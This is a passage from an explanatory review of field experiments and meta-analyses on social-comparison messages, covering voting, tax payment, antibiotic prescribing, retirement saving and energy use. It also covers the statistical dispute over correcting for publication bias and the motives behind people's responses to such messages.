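Messages about what other people do have raised voter turnout, brought in late tax payments sooner and led doctors to prescribe fewer antibiotics. Similar messages have also failed, and at one American company they discouraged some employees from saving for retirement. Results vary more than in the energy trials, partly because the messages themselves vary more. Opower sent much the same letter everywhere, while a letter about voting might also threaten to tell the neighbours whether the recipient voted.

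### Voters

For *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (2008), Gerber, Green and Larimer picked about 80,000 of 180,002 households at random and mailed each one of four letters before Michigan's August 2006 primary. The mildest reminded people that voting is a civic duty. The second added that researchers would use public records to study whether they voted. The third listed which members of the household had voted in past elections, and the fourth also listed which neighbours had. People who got either of the last two letters could expect an updated list after the election, and in the fourth group the neighbours would see it too.

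Turnout was 29.7% among people who got no letter. It was 31.5% with the reminder, 32.2% with the news that researchers were watching, 34.5% with the household's own record and 37.8% with the neighbours' records. The strongest letter raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points. According to Gerber and colleagues, that is about the effect of a visit from a door-to-door canvasser and roughly ten times the effect of ordinary campaign mail.

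Most of that increase did not require comparison, since the third letter contained nothing about neighbours and still raised turnout by 4.8 points. The fourth added another 3.3, but it let people see whether their neighbours voted and also let their neighbours see whether they did. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of comparison from that of surveillance. Surveillance seems the more likely cause, because a list on which only some neighbours voted is weak evidence that voting is normal but gives people good reason to worry about what their neighbours will think.

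According to J-PAL, the effect faded over time, perhaps partly because interest in a historic presidential contest overshadowed it. Many households that received their neighbours' records also phoned the number on the letter to ask to come off the mailing list.

### Taxpayers

The UK's tax authority ran two trials on people who had declared their income but missed the July payment deadline. *The Behavioralist As Tax Collector* (Hallsworth, List and colleagues, 2017) reports results for 101,471 people in 2011 and 119,527 in 2012. Everyone got a reminder letter, and most people, chosen at random, got one with an extra sentence or two. The researchers then compared the share of each group that paid within 23 days.

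| Wording added to the reminder | Extra payers in 2011 (percentage points) | Extra payers in 2012 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nine out of ten people pay on time | 1.3 | not tested |
| Nine out of ten people in the UK pay on time | 2.1 | not tested |
| The same, plus "you are in the very small minority" who have not paid | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| The "very small minority" sentence alone | not tested | 4.7 |
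| The great majority in the UK pay on time | not tested | 1.4 |
| The great majority in your local area pay on time | not tested | 2.2 |
| Most people with a debt like yours have paid by now | not tested | 3.0 |
| Both the local sentence and the debt sentence | not tested | 5.0 |
| We are charging you interest | not tested | 3.9 |
| Ways to pay, and whom to contact | not tested | 3.2 |

In 2012, about a third of people who got the plain reminder paid within 23 days, so an extra 5 percentage points is a sizeable gain from adding one or two sentences. But the reminder itself had a larger effect. In 2011, the authority sent some letters six days later than others, and people who had already received the plain reminder were 6.7 percentage points more likely to have paid than people still waiting for it.

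The fact that most people pay on time added little by itself. Telling people they were in a small minority added much more, and about as much without the nine-out-of-ten figure as with it. The sentence about interest, which doesn't mention other people, did nearly as well as the best comparisons.

The "very small minority" wording may have worked partly as a threat. In a later laboratory test, participants rated the three strongest wordings and the local one as more threatening than the plain sentence about the UK. They did not think the authority was any more likely to catch them. Hallsworth and colleagues treat these results as weak evidence.

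In the same trials, descriptive norms raised payment by 1.4 points more on average than injunctive ones. Telling people that "88% of people agree" that everyone should pay on time raised payment by 3.4 points, while "nine out of ten people agree" raised it by only 1.7. The researchers suggest that the exact figure seemed more credible.

People mostly paid sooner, and it isn't clear that they paid more in the end. The strongest wordings brought payment forward by two to three days on average. The thirteen wordings in the second trial brought in about £9.3 million earlier, but the authority was going to pursue these debts anyway, with phone calls and eventually visits. After 70 days, most of the effects in the second trial were smaller but still detectable. People who had also paid late in one of the previous two years responded less.

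### Doctors

In September 2014, England's Chief Medical Officer wrote to 3,227 family doctors whose practices prescribed a lot of antibiotics. Hallsworth, Chadborn and colleagues (2016), in *Provision of social norm feedback to high prescribers of antibiotics*, had identified 1,581 practices in the top fifth for prescribing in their area, excluding extreme outliers, and assigned half of them to get the letter. It told doctors that their practice prescribed more antibiotics than 80% of nearby practices. It also suggested giving patients self-care advice, offering a delayed prescription, and discussing the issue with colleagues.

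Over the next six months, pharmacies dispensed 3.3% fewer antibiotics for the practices that got the letter than for the others. The standardised effect was 0.19, compared with about 0.04 for the energy letters, partly because medical practices differ from each other less than homes do. Printing and postage came to six pence for each prescription avoided. The effect showed no sign of fading during that time. The other practices then got the letter too, and the gap closed.

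The trial can't show how much of the reduction came from the comparison, since the other practices got no letter. A letter from the country's most senior doctor with practical advice might have worked without the comparison. The researchers did not measure patients' health, though nearly all the reduction was in the types of antibiotic that doctors usually give for coughs, colds and sore throats, which often don't need antibiotics. According to *A systematic review of national interventions and policies to optimize antibiotic use*, the letter worked again when officials repeated it in 2017.

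A year later, *Provision of social norms feedback to general practices* (Gold, Ratajczak and colleagues, 2021) tested a variant, a letter to practices whose prescribing had risen by more than 4% in each of the two previous years. The letter told them that 80% of practices in England had held their prescribing steady or reduced it. Among 920 practices, it made no difference. Many of these practices were not especially high prescribers, so their doctors may have seen nothing wrong with an increase. Prescribing was also falling whether or not practices received the letter, which left less for it to change.

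**Monthly emails in Boston and Los Angeles.** *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) studied 248 clinicians at 47 practices. Some received a monthly email comparing their rate of unnecessary antibiotic prescribing with that of the tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates. The email told clinicians in that tenth that they were "top performers" and told the rest that they were not. Over 18 months, the rate fell by 5.2 percentage points more among clinicians who received the emails than in the control practices. The control rate fell by 11 points, perhaps because the clinicians had volunteered for a study of their prescribing and had all been trained on the guidelines.

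CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that a year after the emails stopped, the rate in the email group had risen from 4.8% to 6.3%, while the control group's had fallen from 14.2% to 11.8%. Part of the remaining gap existed before the trial, when the email group already prescribed about four points less, but the difference was still statistically significant in a model that allowed for differences between practices and between clinicians. Prompting doctors to justify each antibiotic in writing had also worked during the trial, but its effect was no longer detectable a year later. The researchers suggest that doctors quickly noticed when the prompts disappeared, while the emails may have changed how they saw themselves.

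The effect of such feedback doesn't always last this well. *Analysis of Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* reports that in another American programme, with 28 practices, prescribing for respiratory illnesses was higher after the feedback stopped. The paper only compares prescribing before and after, so a bad season for infections could also explain the increase.

Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older and disabled people, sent a letter to doctors who prescribed unusually large amounts of opioids and other tightly controlled drugs, telling them that their prescribing was very different from their peers'. Sacarny, Yokum and colleagues (2016) report in *Medicare Letters To Curb Overprescribing Of Controlled Substances Had No Detectable Effect* that the letter changed nothing they could measure. Sacarny told Medical Xpress (2016) that the team was already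 experimenting with different designs.

A later trial, on the antipsychotic quetiapine (also sold as Seroquel), used stronger letters. Medicare identified the 5,055 primary care doctors who prescribed the most quetiapine and sent about half of them up to three letters saying that they prescribed far more than their peers and were under review. The other half got an unrelated letter. Over nine months, the warned doctors prescribed 11.1% less quetiapine than the others (Sacarny, Barnett and colleagues, 2018).

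Their patients received only 3.9% less, presumably because some of them got the drug from another doctor. Over two years, the reduction for patients was 5.6%, according to J-PAL's *The Effect of Informative Letters on the Prescription and Receipt of Seroquel*. The researchers found no increase in deaths or hospital use in the first nine months. The review may explain why the two letters had different effects, but the second trial also involved a different drug and repeated mailings.

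### Savers and carbon emitters

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Providing Peer Information on Retirement Savings Decisions*, tested comparison at a large American manufacturer. They sent simplified forms to employees who were saving little or nothing in the company's pension plan. Employees could join or pay in more by returning the form. Some forms, chosen at random, also gave the share of colleagues of a similar age who were already in the plan or saving at least 6% of their pay.

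This extra line reduced saving among employees who were not in the plan and whom the company did not enrol automatically. The researchers also varied the width of the age group, which changed the percentage an employee saw, and higher percentages led to less saving. They think learning how many colleagues were ahead discouraged people, since the reaction was strongest among those on relatively low pay. The people who saved less here were already behind the group, unlike in the boomerang effect.

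Schleich and Fanghella (2026), in *When Social Comparisons Backfire*, describe a milder failure. They estimated the carbon footprints of 1,825 German adults, asked them to guess how they ranked, and told a randomly chosen group their actual rank. Nearly two-thirds had underestimated their footprint relative to other people's. Participants could then spend up to €100 on European emission allowances, which companies need to pollute. The purchase was real for some participants, also chosen at random.

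On average, the comparison made no difference to how much people spent. Low emitters who learned that they were below average spent more, while high emitters did not change, so "backfire" in the title is a little strong. In the journal abstract, Fanghella and Schleich write that people who got bad news reduced their efforts or left them unchanged, but in the article they treat a real reduction only as a possibility. Still, the pattern is the reverse of the one in home energy reports, where heavy users cut the most. They point out that using less electricity also saves a household money, while buying an allowance only costs money. The purchase was also a single decision in a survey, so it doesn't show whether high emitters would later have driven less or turned down the heating.

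### Workers

In most of these messages, the sender chose the group that people were compared with. HCAMag's *Peer comparison as a motivator* (2025) describes an experiment with over 6,500 participants that let some workers choose whom to be compared with. The researchers assigned others either a random peer or the peer they predicted would motivate them most.

Asking workers to compare themselves with a targeted peer, a high performer, raised productivity by 14.2% and reported stress by 55%. Workers who chose their own peer had similar gains in output with a much smaller rise in stress. Both groups produced more than workers with a random peer. The output gain was similar to that from a 10% pay rise.

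The output figures suggest that workers generally did not pick somebody easy to beat and then relax. Workers were more stressed when they were assigned a peer other than the one they would have preferred, and letting them choose removed that mismatch. John Trougakos, who studies organisations at the University of Toronto, told HCAMag that he would not rely on comparison as a long-term method, because the stress could eventually lead to burnout and cancel out the gains.

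### What separates success from failure

These trials differ in so many ways that any explanation of the pattern is partly guesswork. Comparison seems to work better when people can close the gap, accept the comparison group as relevant, know what to do next and think someone is watching. None of these conditions is enough by itself, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

How much people would have to give up to match the group seems to matter more than how far they are from it. The heaviest electricity users were far from the group and still responded. A doctor loses little by writing fewer prescriptions for colds, but a low-paid employee has to give up part of each pay cheque to save as much as colleagues do.

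The tax trials give modest support for the idea that comparison works better when people accept the group as relevant. Comparing people with others who had a similar debt worked somewhat better than comparing them with people in the UK generally, but the difference between using the local area and the whole country could be chance. People also have to notice the comparison. *Framing and Social Information Nudges at Wikipedia* (Linek and Traxler, 2021) analysed six trials of donation banners in Germany. Changing the stated number or share of other people who donated had no detectable effect, and a survey suggested this was because most of the changes did not alter what readers believed about other donors. Many readers probably skim the banner.

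A banner saying that "only" 115,000 people had donated brought in 22% more donations per view than the same banner with "already" in place of "only". When people give to a common cause, learning that many others have given may suggest that their own money isn't needed. If so, a high descriptive norm can discourage people for a reason unrelated to envy or shame.

**A clear action.** Paying an overdue bill and voting on a given day are very clear actions, and the English doctors had three specific suggestions to follow. But clear instructions can help without a comparison, as the tax letters that explained how to pay did. And the employees at the manufacturer saved less when shown a comparison, even though they had a simple form.

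**Someone watching.** This explanation has the strongest support, because the Michigan experiment increased the pressure step by step and turnout rose each time. *What motivates people to pay their taxes?*, by Floyd, Hallsworth and colleagues, reports further tax experiments in which messages about the tax collector's monitoring and enforcement were the main drivers of compliance. Debra Goff, a specialist in antibiotic use who was not involved in the Boston and Los Angeles trial, told CIDRAP that people comply when they know they are being watched.

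Comparison can work without people being watched, since the comparison in the Georgia water letters worked better than an appeal from the same utility. But the largest effects in this section involved people who were being watched, so they are a poor guide to what an AI assistant could achieve in a private conversation. A user who hears that they spend more on takeaway food than similar people doesn't have to face neighbours or satisfy a tax collector. The energy and water letters are a closer match, and their effects were a few per cent at most.

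## How far can the published evidence be trusted?

The large utility trials are good evidence that comparison messages change energy use a little. Reviews that pool published trials report much larger average effects, but these estimates are probably several times too high because disappointing results often go unpublished. Statisticians disagree about whether any average effect remains after correcting for the unpublished results.

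These reviews use meta-analysis, which combines the results of many trials into one average. In May 2025 Hoppen and colleagues published the first meta-analysis of social comparison to span the behavioural sciences. It covers 79 randomised trials with 1,356,521 participants, on behaviours as varied as saving water, drinking less and practising basketball free throws. The table gives the reviews' averages as standardised effects (*g*), where a positive number means people changed in the direction the researchers wanted.

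| Compared with | Measurement | Trials | Average effect | Prediction interval | Certainty of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | First | 37 | 0.17 | −0.12 to 0.46 | Low |
| Another treatment | First | 42 | 0.23 | −0.17 to 0.63 | Very low |
| No treatment | Last | 13 | 0.10 | 0.06 to 0.13 | Moderate |
| Another treatment | Last | 6 | 0.24 | −0.20 to 0.76 | Low |

The first measurement came 3.7 months after the message on average. In trials that measured more than once, the last came after 6.2 months.

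A prediction interval is the range in which the true effect in a similar new trial would probably fall. Three of the four intervals cross zero, so a new comparison message might do a fair amount of good, do nothing or backfire slightly. The average of 0.17 is therefore a poor forecast for any one message.

Social comparison did better against other treatments than against no treatment, which is odd because a rival treatment should be harder to beat. The trials' different aims may explain this. Most of those with a rival treatment tried to increase a good behaviour, while 32 of the 37 without one tried to reduce a bad behaviour. But the trials with a rival treatment also showed clearer signs of publication bias, which occurs when studies with positive results are more likely to be published.

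Hoppen and colleagues reported some concern about the randomisation in 63 of the 79 trials, often because the papers said too little about it. In 66 trials, they had some concern that the researchers had picked which results to report, because few had published an analysis plan in advance.

Only 14 trials used comparison alone, while 57 combined it with other techniques, usually repeated feedback on the person's own behaviour. The most direct test of what comparison adds comes from eight trials that gave one group the full combination and another group the same combination without comparison. The difference between the groups was 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.02 to 0.47, so the difference could be due to chance.

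Despite the total of 1.36 million participants, the average effect depends heavily on small trials, where publication bias distorts results most. Data in *Z-Curve Publication Bias Diagnostics* (Bartoš, 2025) show that a single trial in China, with an effect of 0.44, supplied 395,204 of the 578,792 people in the comparisons with no treatment. Hoppen and colleagues' method assumes that the true effect differs from trial to trial, so beyond a certain size, extra participants add almost nothing to a trial's weight. By a rough calculation, the Chinese trial counted only about two and a half times as much as a Canadian trial with 179 people.

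### Correcting for results that nobody published

Suppose many teams each test a message whose true standardised effect is 0.04, with 100 people in each group. Chance would typically move each result by about 0.14, so roughly 40% of the teams would find an effect in the wrong direction. If those teams publish nothing, the published results will average 0.13, about three times the true effect. If journals also require statistical significance, every published effect will be at least about 0.28.

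Researchers have several ways to estimate what is missing. One of them, **trim-and-fill**, starts with a funnel plot, which charts each trial's effect against its precision. Large trials should cluster near the average and small ones scatter evenly on both sides, forming a symmetrical funnel. If small trials with poor results are missing, one side looks thin. The method removes the most extreme small trials from the fuller side until the funnel is symmetrical, then finds the centre of the remaining trials. It then puts the removed trials back and adds an imaginary mirror image of each on the other side of that centre.

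When Hoppen and colleagues used this method on the 42 comparisons with another treatment, it added ten imaginary trials and the average fell from 0.23 to 0.15. Among the trials in that set that tried to reduce a bad behaviour, it fell from 0.11 to 0.04, which could be chance. They did not correct the 0.17, because Egger's test showed no sign that the funnel was lopsided.

**Regression on precision** plots each trial's effect against its standard error, fits a line, and extends it to a standard error of zero, where an infinitely large trial would be. For example, if trials with a standard error of 0.2 average an effect of 0.26, and those with a standard error of 0.1 average 0.15, the line gives an effect of 0.04 at zero error. The common versions are PET, which fits a straight line, and PEESE, which fits a curve. Both adjust for larger effects in small trials as if bias caused them. But some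 small trials may really have larger effects, perhaps because the researchers visited each participant instead of posting a letter.

**Selection models** estimate how likely each kind of result was to be published. If 20 results lie just above the threshold for statistical significance and only 5 just below it, journals are probably publishing the weaker results about a quarter as often. The model then counts each of those 5 as 4. Researchers using it have to assume where the thresholds are and how the full set of results was distributed, usually as a bell curve.

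Each correction method works well only if its assumptions hold. *Meta-analyses in psychology often overestimate evidence for and size of effects* describes a "Catch-22" in which researchers need to know the underlying conditions to choose the right correction, but need the right correction to learn those conditions.

**Robust Bayesian meta-analysis** (RoBMA) avoids the choice by averaging across models. It fits models with and without an average effect, with and without real differences between trials, and with eight forms of publication bias or none. It gives the most weight to the models that best predict the published results. RoBMA also gives a Bayes factor, which is how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. By convention, 3 to 10 is moderate evidence and more than 10 is strong.

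### The re-analysis and the reply

Bartoš, Irsova and colleagues, in *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals Evidence Against Social Comparison*, applied RoBMA, a method that adjusts for publication bias, to Hoppen and colleagues' data and concluded that the effect "disappears entirely". *Z-Curve Plot* (Bartoš and Schimmack, 2025) works through the analysis for the 37 comparisons against no treatment. After adjustment, the average effect fell from 0.17 to −0.008 (95% interval −0.174 to 0.059). The data were about six times more likely if the true average was zero than if it was not, which is moderate evidence against an average effect.

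The evidence for publication bias itself is much stronger. If the published trials were a fair sample, more of them should have found small changes in the wrong direction. Models that included publication bias predicted the data 440 times better than models without it. In Bartoš's software output, a result in the wrong direction was only about 8% as likely to be published as a clearly positive one. The output also gives an estimate of about 55 missing trials, with a plausible range of 25 to 122.

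Egger's test missed this because it is designed to detect unusually large effects in small trials. Here, results seem to have been selected mainly by their direction, which can leave the funnel plot fairly symmetrical.

Hoppen and colleagues replied in July 2025 with *On the role of different publication bias adjustment methods in meta-analysis*. They agreed that publication bias can inflate an average, but disputed that RoBMA corrects for it better than their own method. They also objected to how Bartoš and colleagues had implemented RoBMA. On these data, the method Hoppen and colleagues used does look weaker, since Egger's test gave them no reason to correct the 0.17. But even if RoBMA is better at detecting bias, it could still get the size of the correction wrong.

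Schimmack, who co-wrote *Z-Curve Plot*, made that case in a September 2026 blog post, *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*. The post simulates sets of trials with a true average effect of 0.20 and keeps only the trials with positive results. Over 100 simulations, RoBMA's estimates averaged 0.065. In 31% of the simulations, the RoBMA analysis showed moderate evidence that the true average was zero.

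Positive results alone can't show how many negative ones there were. A true average of 0.20 and one near zero can leave much the same published record if different numbers of trials are missing. RoBMA's default settings then pull the estimate towards zero, because they assign higher initial probability to small effects than to large ones, and half of the total to an average of exactly zero.

The simulation was harsher than the real case, since its true effects varied about twice as widely and it left out all negative results. The pull towards zero also cannot explain the estimate for social comparison, because Bartoš's output implies that even the models that allowed for an effect put it at about −0.06 on average. That would mean comparison makes people behave worse on average, which is hard to believe, so the models may have overestimated how many failed studies are missing.

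*P*-hacking, or trying several analyses until one gives a good enough result, may also have distorted the correction. Even RoBMA could not fully account for a cluster of results just past the looser threshold called marginal significance, and Bartoš and Schimmack suggest that a better model might need to include *p*-hacking. They also warn that correction methods often underestimate the average effect when *p*-hacking is extreme.

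Some comparison messages could work even if the average effect were zero. After the correction, the true effects still had a standard deviation of about 0.2. If they follow a bell curve around zero, about a sixth of messages have an effect above 0.2, and about as many backfire by more than 0.2. *Why Most Meta-Analyses (in Psychology) Could Be False* (2026) argues that when a calculation like this implies many large backfires that nobody has reported, the more likely explanation is that the effects don't follow a bell curve.

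### The same dispute over nudges and health messages

Researchers had already had a similar argument about nudges. Mertens and colleagues reported in 2022 that nudges had an average effect of 0.43. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) used RoBMA to adjust for that bias and estimated the effect at 0.04, with a Bayes factor so close to 1 that the data favoured neither an effect nor its absence. Critics objected that the pooled nudges were too different for an average to mean anything. In a *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues wrote that they should have put "No Overall Evidence" in the title, because some nudges might work.

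Estimates of distortion in the nudge literature also depend heavily on how researchers model *p*-hacking. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) models it separately from selective publication and estimates that *p*-hacking offset 54% of the distortion.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoided much of the problem of selective publication by collecting every trial run by two large American nudge units, published or not. These nudges increased the share of people who did what the sender wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. This suggests that small effects can be real even where the published average is far too high.

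Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging*, examined 89 studies of health messages, 27 of which told people how they compared with others. Correcting for publication bias with a method called RoBMA reduced the average effect from 0.14 to 0.01, and they concluded that such messages don't improve health behaviour. As labelled, their Bayes factor would favour an effect, but the label is probably reversed. When they kept only the studies with a low risk of bias, the uncorrected average rose to 0.19, which doesn't fit the idea that poor studies had inflated it.

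### Small trials and large ones

*No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed 144 estimates from 91 field studies that tried to make people's behaviour greener without financial incentives or regulation. The average effect fell from 0.093 to zero after correction, with a Bayes factor of 63.5 in favour of no effect. For the 32 estimates of social comparison, the average fell from 0.077 to 0.008, with a Bayes factor of 7.2 in favour of no effect.

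The overall result depends on one kind of bias correction. Almost all the weight went to PET, which treats larger effects in small trials as bias. When Hardaker and colleagues removed PET and PEESE and relied on selection models, the average effect rose from zero to 0.064. The Bayes factor in favour of zero fell from 63.5 to 0.78, which favours neither side. The result for social comparison weakened much less. Its average rose to 0.021, and the Bayes factor in favour of zero was still 4.0.

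Their results by trial size show why the choice matters so much. Positive numbers here mean greener behaviour.

| People in each group | Estimates | Average before correction | Average after full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 82 | 0.335 | 0.160 |
| 100 to 500 | 45 | 0.137 | −0.003 |
| More than 500 | 17 | 0.028 | 0.021 |

Before correction, the average effect in the smallest trials was twelve times that in the largest. Publication bias would produce this pattern, but so would more intensive treatment in the small trials. Either way, the large trials are the best guide to the effect of a mass mailing. Their average effect barely changed after correction, and the evidence was almost evenly balanced on whether it differed from zero.

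A Bayes factor favouring zero can also mislead when the plausible effects are tiny. Hardaker and colleagues tested zero against a wide range of possible effects, with only about 4% of the probability between −0.05 and 0.05. A true effect of 0.03 would be closer to zero than to most of that range. Widening their starting assumptions from half to twice the usual width raised the overall Bayes factor from 30 to 117 on the same data.

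These verdicts are not independent. The re-analyses of social comparison, nudges, health messages and climate studies all rely on RoBMA, and Bartoš, who helped develop it, co-wrote all of them except the health review. Some trials probably appear in more than one re-analysis.

### Why a utility can detect a 2% saving

The utility trials and the re-analyses conflict less than their conclusions suggest. For homes that use an average of 30.1 kWh a day, with a standard deviation of 16.7, a 2% electricity saving is a standardised effect of only 0.036.

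A trial needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*², or 15.7 / *d*², people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect *d* at the usual threshold for significance. For an effect of 0.036, that is roughly 12,000 homes with letters and 12,000 without. The table shows several of this section's effects as electricity savings for the same homes, with the trial size needed to detect each one.

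| Effect | Standardised effect | Equivalent electricity saving | Total homes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoppen and colleagues, against no treatment | 0.17 | 9.4% | 1,100 |
| Hardaker and colleagues, social comparison before correction | 0.077 | 4.3% | 5,300 |
| Early energy letters (2% saving) | 0.036 | 2.0% | 24,000 |
| Hardaker and colleagues, largest trials before correction | 0.028 | 1.6% | 40,000 |
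| Average of 111 energy trials (1.31% saving) | 0.024 | 1.3% | 56,000 |
| Hardaker and colleagues, social comparison after correction | 0.008 | 0.4% | 490,000 |

No large utility trial has found an average saving close to 9.4%. The largest trials in the climate data imply a saving of 1.6%, which is between the early Opower results and the later average. This close match is partly luck, because those trials also cover behaviour other than electricity use.

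The Minnesota experiment, with more than 78,000 homes, was large enough to detect even the 1.31% saving. A study with 100 homes in each group would find a significant saving only about 4% of the time if the true saving was 2%, and about 2.5% of the time if the letters did nothing. To be significant, its estimate would have to be 15% or more, which would overstate a 2% saving. Statisticians can't distinguish a 2% saving from none using a collection of such studies, however carefully they correct the results.

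Utilities also have the advantage of old meter readings, which predict much of the variation between homes. A large house that used a lot last year will probably do so again. If past use explains three-quarters of the variation, adjusting for it cuts the number of homes needed from 24,000 to about 6,000. Researchers who first survey their participants on the day of the experiment have no such records.

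Publication bias is also a poor explanation for the energy savings. Journals did not choose which of the 111 Opower trials Allcott counted, and households saved energy on average in every one. A more serious worry is that the evidence depends on the vendor's figures.

The re-analyses are compatible with a 2% saving. The interval for the 37 comparisons with no treatment extends to 0.059, equivalent to a saving of 3.3% in these homes, and the interval for the 32 climate estimates runs from zero to 0.155, equivalent to 8.6%. "Moderate evidence" that the average effect across many kinds of message is zero does not rule out a small effect from one particular letter.

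The correction matters more for uses that nobody has tested on this scale, such as an AI assistant's remark about takeaway food. Suppose users' monthly spending on takeaways has a standard deviation of $200. An effect of 0.17 would cut the average user's spending by $34 a month, and an effect of 0.04 by $8. The smaller figure is the safer guess, and the true effect could easily be zero.

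## Why do people respond to comparison, and what does it cost them?

A comparison may change what people do by informing them, because what other people manage is evidence of what is feasible or sensible. It may also remind them of something they already meant to do, or work on their wish to fit in, their wish to win, or their feelings of shame and pride. These explanations lead to different predictions, but a trial that only records electricity use can't distinguish between them.

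| If a comparison mainly | we would expect |
|---|---|
| informs people | an effect only on those who learn something new, and little from repeating it |
| reminds them | a jump after each message that fades before the next, even when the figures are no surprise |
| invites them to conform | movement towards the group from both sides, especially if they identify with it |
| makes them compete | the most effort from people who are close behind |
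| causes shame or pride | people with poor results paying to avoid it, and a bigger effect with an audience |

The backsliding between the early energy letters suggests that the letters worked partly as reminders. But later letters also contained new information. *The Welfare Effects of Nudges* (Allcott and Kessler, 2016) studied reports on gas use in New York State, where about half of households saw their ranking against average or efficient neighbours change within a year. The tips also changed with every letter. The extra savings from later letters therefore don't prove that people only needed reminding.

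It is hard to tell whether people are conforming to a comparison or learning from it. Low users who increase their consumption may be trying to fit in, or they may have concluded that they were being more careful than they needed to be. How strongly people identify with the group is a better test of conformity. *Social Norms and Identity Relevance* (Christensen, Rothgerber and colleagues, 2004) found that people who identified more with a group felt better about following its norms than about breaking them. The pattern was clear for injunctive norms (what members should do) and less consistent for descriptive norms (what members actually do). People may therefore get little emotional reward from matching a bare average unless they also see it as a standard they ought to meet.

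### Does it help to be close behind?

If people respond because they want to win, a small gap should motivate them more than a large one. Bogard, Delmas and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Target, distance, and valence* by giving people false feedback. UCLA Anderson Review, published by the researchers' own university, describes the experiment in *When Feedback Backfires and When It Works*. More than 400 people tracked their steps for a week with a phone app. The researchers then told a randomly chosen group that they were 4% behind the top fifth of walkers their age, and told the rest that they were 39% behind. The next week, those told they were 39% behind took about 1,500 fewer steps on average. They were also more doubtful that they could reach the top fifth.

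This result counts against the idea that shame motivates people, since those who were 39% behind had more to be ashamed of. Competition could explain it, but so could information, because a person who is 39% behind has learned that the target is probably out of reach. Both groups got a comparison, so the experiment can't show whether the small gap encouraged people or the large one discouraged them.

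The same paper includes an experiment on electricity use, which Bogard (2022) reprints in detail in *Three Essays on Norms*. Of 101 households in student family housing in Los Angeles, some got weekly emails comparing them with their average neighbours, some with the most efficient fifth, and some got no feedback. Relative to the households without feedback, those compared with the average cut their use by 6.4%, while those compared with efficient neighbours increased theirs by 3.7%. If this is right, it counts against Opower's usual headline, which compares households with their efficient neighbours.

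But 101 homes are too few to establish it. By a rough calculation, even if past use explained three-quarters of the variation between homes, chance would typically move the gap between two of these groups by about 8%. The gap between the two kinds of feedback was about 10%. The paper gives much smaller margins of error, based on 1.3 million quarter-hourly meter readings, but extra readings from the same homes reduce the uncertainty much less than adding more homes would.

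UCLA's article also highlights a finding that members of environmental organisations responded better to comparison with efficient neighbours than with the average. That would support the idea that people conform to groups they admire. However, only 7% of the participants were members, or about seven households divided among three groups.

The researchers also estimated that a household receiving only favourable feedback would cut its use by 22%, and one receiving only unfavourable feedback would increase it by 15%. The direction of cause is unclear, because a household that cuts its use also gets better feedback. Bogard warns that these estimates need caution because the researchers randomly assigned only the benchmark in this experiment.

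In the large utility trials, the heaviest users were the furthest behind and still cut their use the most. They may not have been trying to catch up. Turning off the radiator in an empty room can save a household a lot with little effort, even if it still uses far more than its efficient neighbours, whereas walking further always takes effort.

### What people will pay to know

Lim (2026), in *To Each Their Own*, separated some of these motives by asking people what a comparison was worth to them. In the experiment, 793 online workers did the same task in two rounds and were paid per piece. Before the second round, they stated how much they would pay to learn, or to avoid learning, the average result of 100 earlier workers. They gave separate answers for learning it before and after the second round, and for each result they might have had in the first. For one worker in ten, these answers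 determined whether they learned the average. Lim randomly assigned the rest to learn it before the second round, after it, or not at all.

Someone who cares only about earnings and has nothing to learn from the average should pay nothing for it, and 32% of the workers fit this description. A competitive person should value the comparison more the better they have done, as 23% did. Another 15% would pay to avoid hearing the average beforehand but didn't mind hearing it afterwards, and they often said it would stress or distract them. The remaining 30% were willing to pay for the average whatever their result and whenever they would hear it. Lim calls this group learning-oriented, but wanting to work better can't explain why they would pay for the average after the last round, when it was too late to use. Some of them said they were curious.

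These attitudes predicted how people worked. Hearing the average beforehand raised the competitive workers' output by 8.7%, and the learning-oriented group also responded more to hearing it beforehand than afterwards. The indifferent and stressed workers, together nearly half of the sample, did not change their effort in either case. Averaging the effect across all 793 workers would have hidden these differences.

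The workers who felt stressed by the comparison did not produce more. They felt this stress even though no boss or colleague would see their result, which suggests that a private conversation with an assistant could have the same effect on some users.

### The same saving, better or worse off

Allcott and Kessler use a simple model to show why the cause of the response matters. A household keeps using gas until *f*′(*e*) − *µ* = *p*, where *e* is its gas use, *f*′(*e*) is the value of one more unit, *µ* is the guilt that unit brings, in money terms, and *p* is the price. Ten cents of guilt per unit therefore cuts gas use as much as a ten-cent price rise. Unlike guilt, though, the price rise brings in money that somebody can spend.

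Suppose a household buys 100 units of gas at $1 each and would buy two fewer if each unit cost ten cents more. After receiving a letter, the household cuts its use to 98 units. The table shows how this affects the household's welfare under three explanations, leaving aside pollution and the cost of the letter.

| What the letter does | Cut in gas use | Gain or loss to the household |
|---|---|---|
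| Shows that the household had overvalued gas by 10 cents a unit | 2% | gains $0.10 |
| Adds 10 cents of guilt for every unit used | 2% | loses $9.90 |
| Adds 10 cents of pride for every unit below 120 | 2% | gains $2.10 |

The gas meter records the same 2% reduction whether the household responds to information, guilt or pride, but the effect on the household differs. With information, it saves $2 and gives up heat worth only $1.90. With guilt, it gives up heat worth $2.10 to save $2, and then feels bad about each of the 98 units it still uses. With pride, it gives up the same $2.10 of heat but feels good about the 22 units it could have used and didn't.

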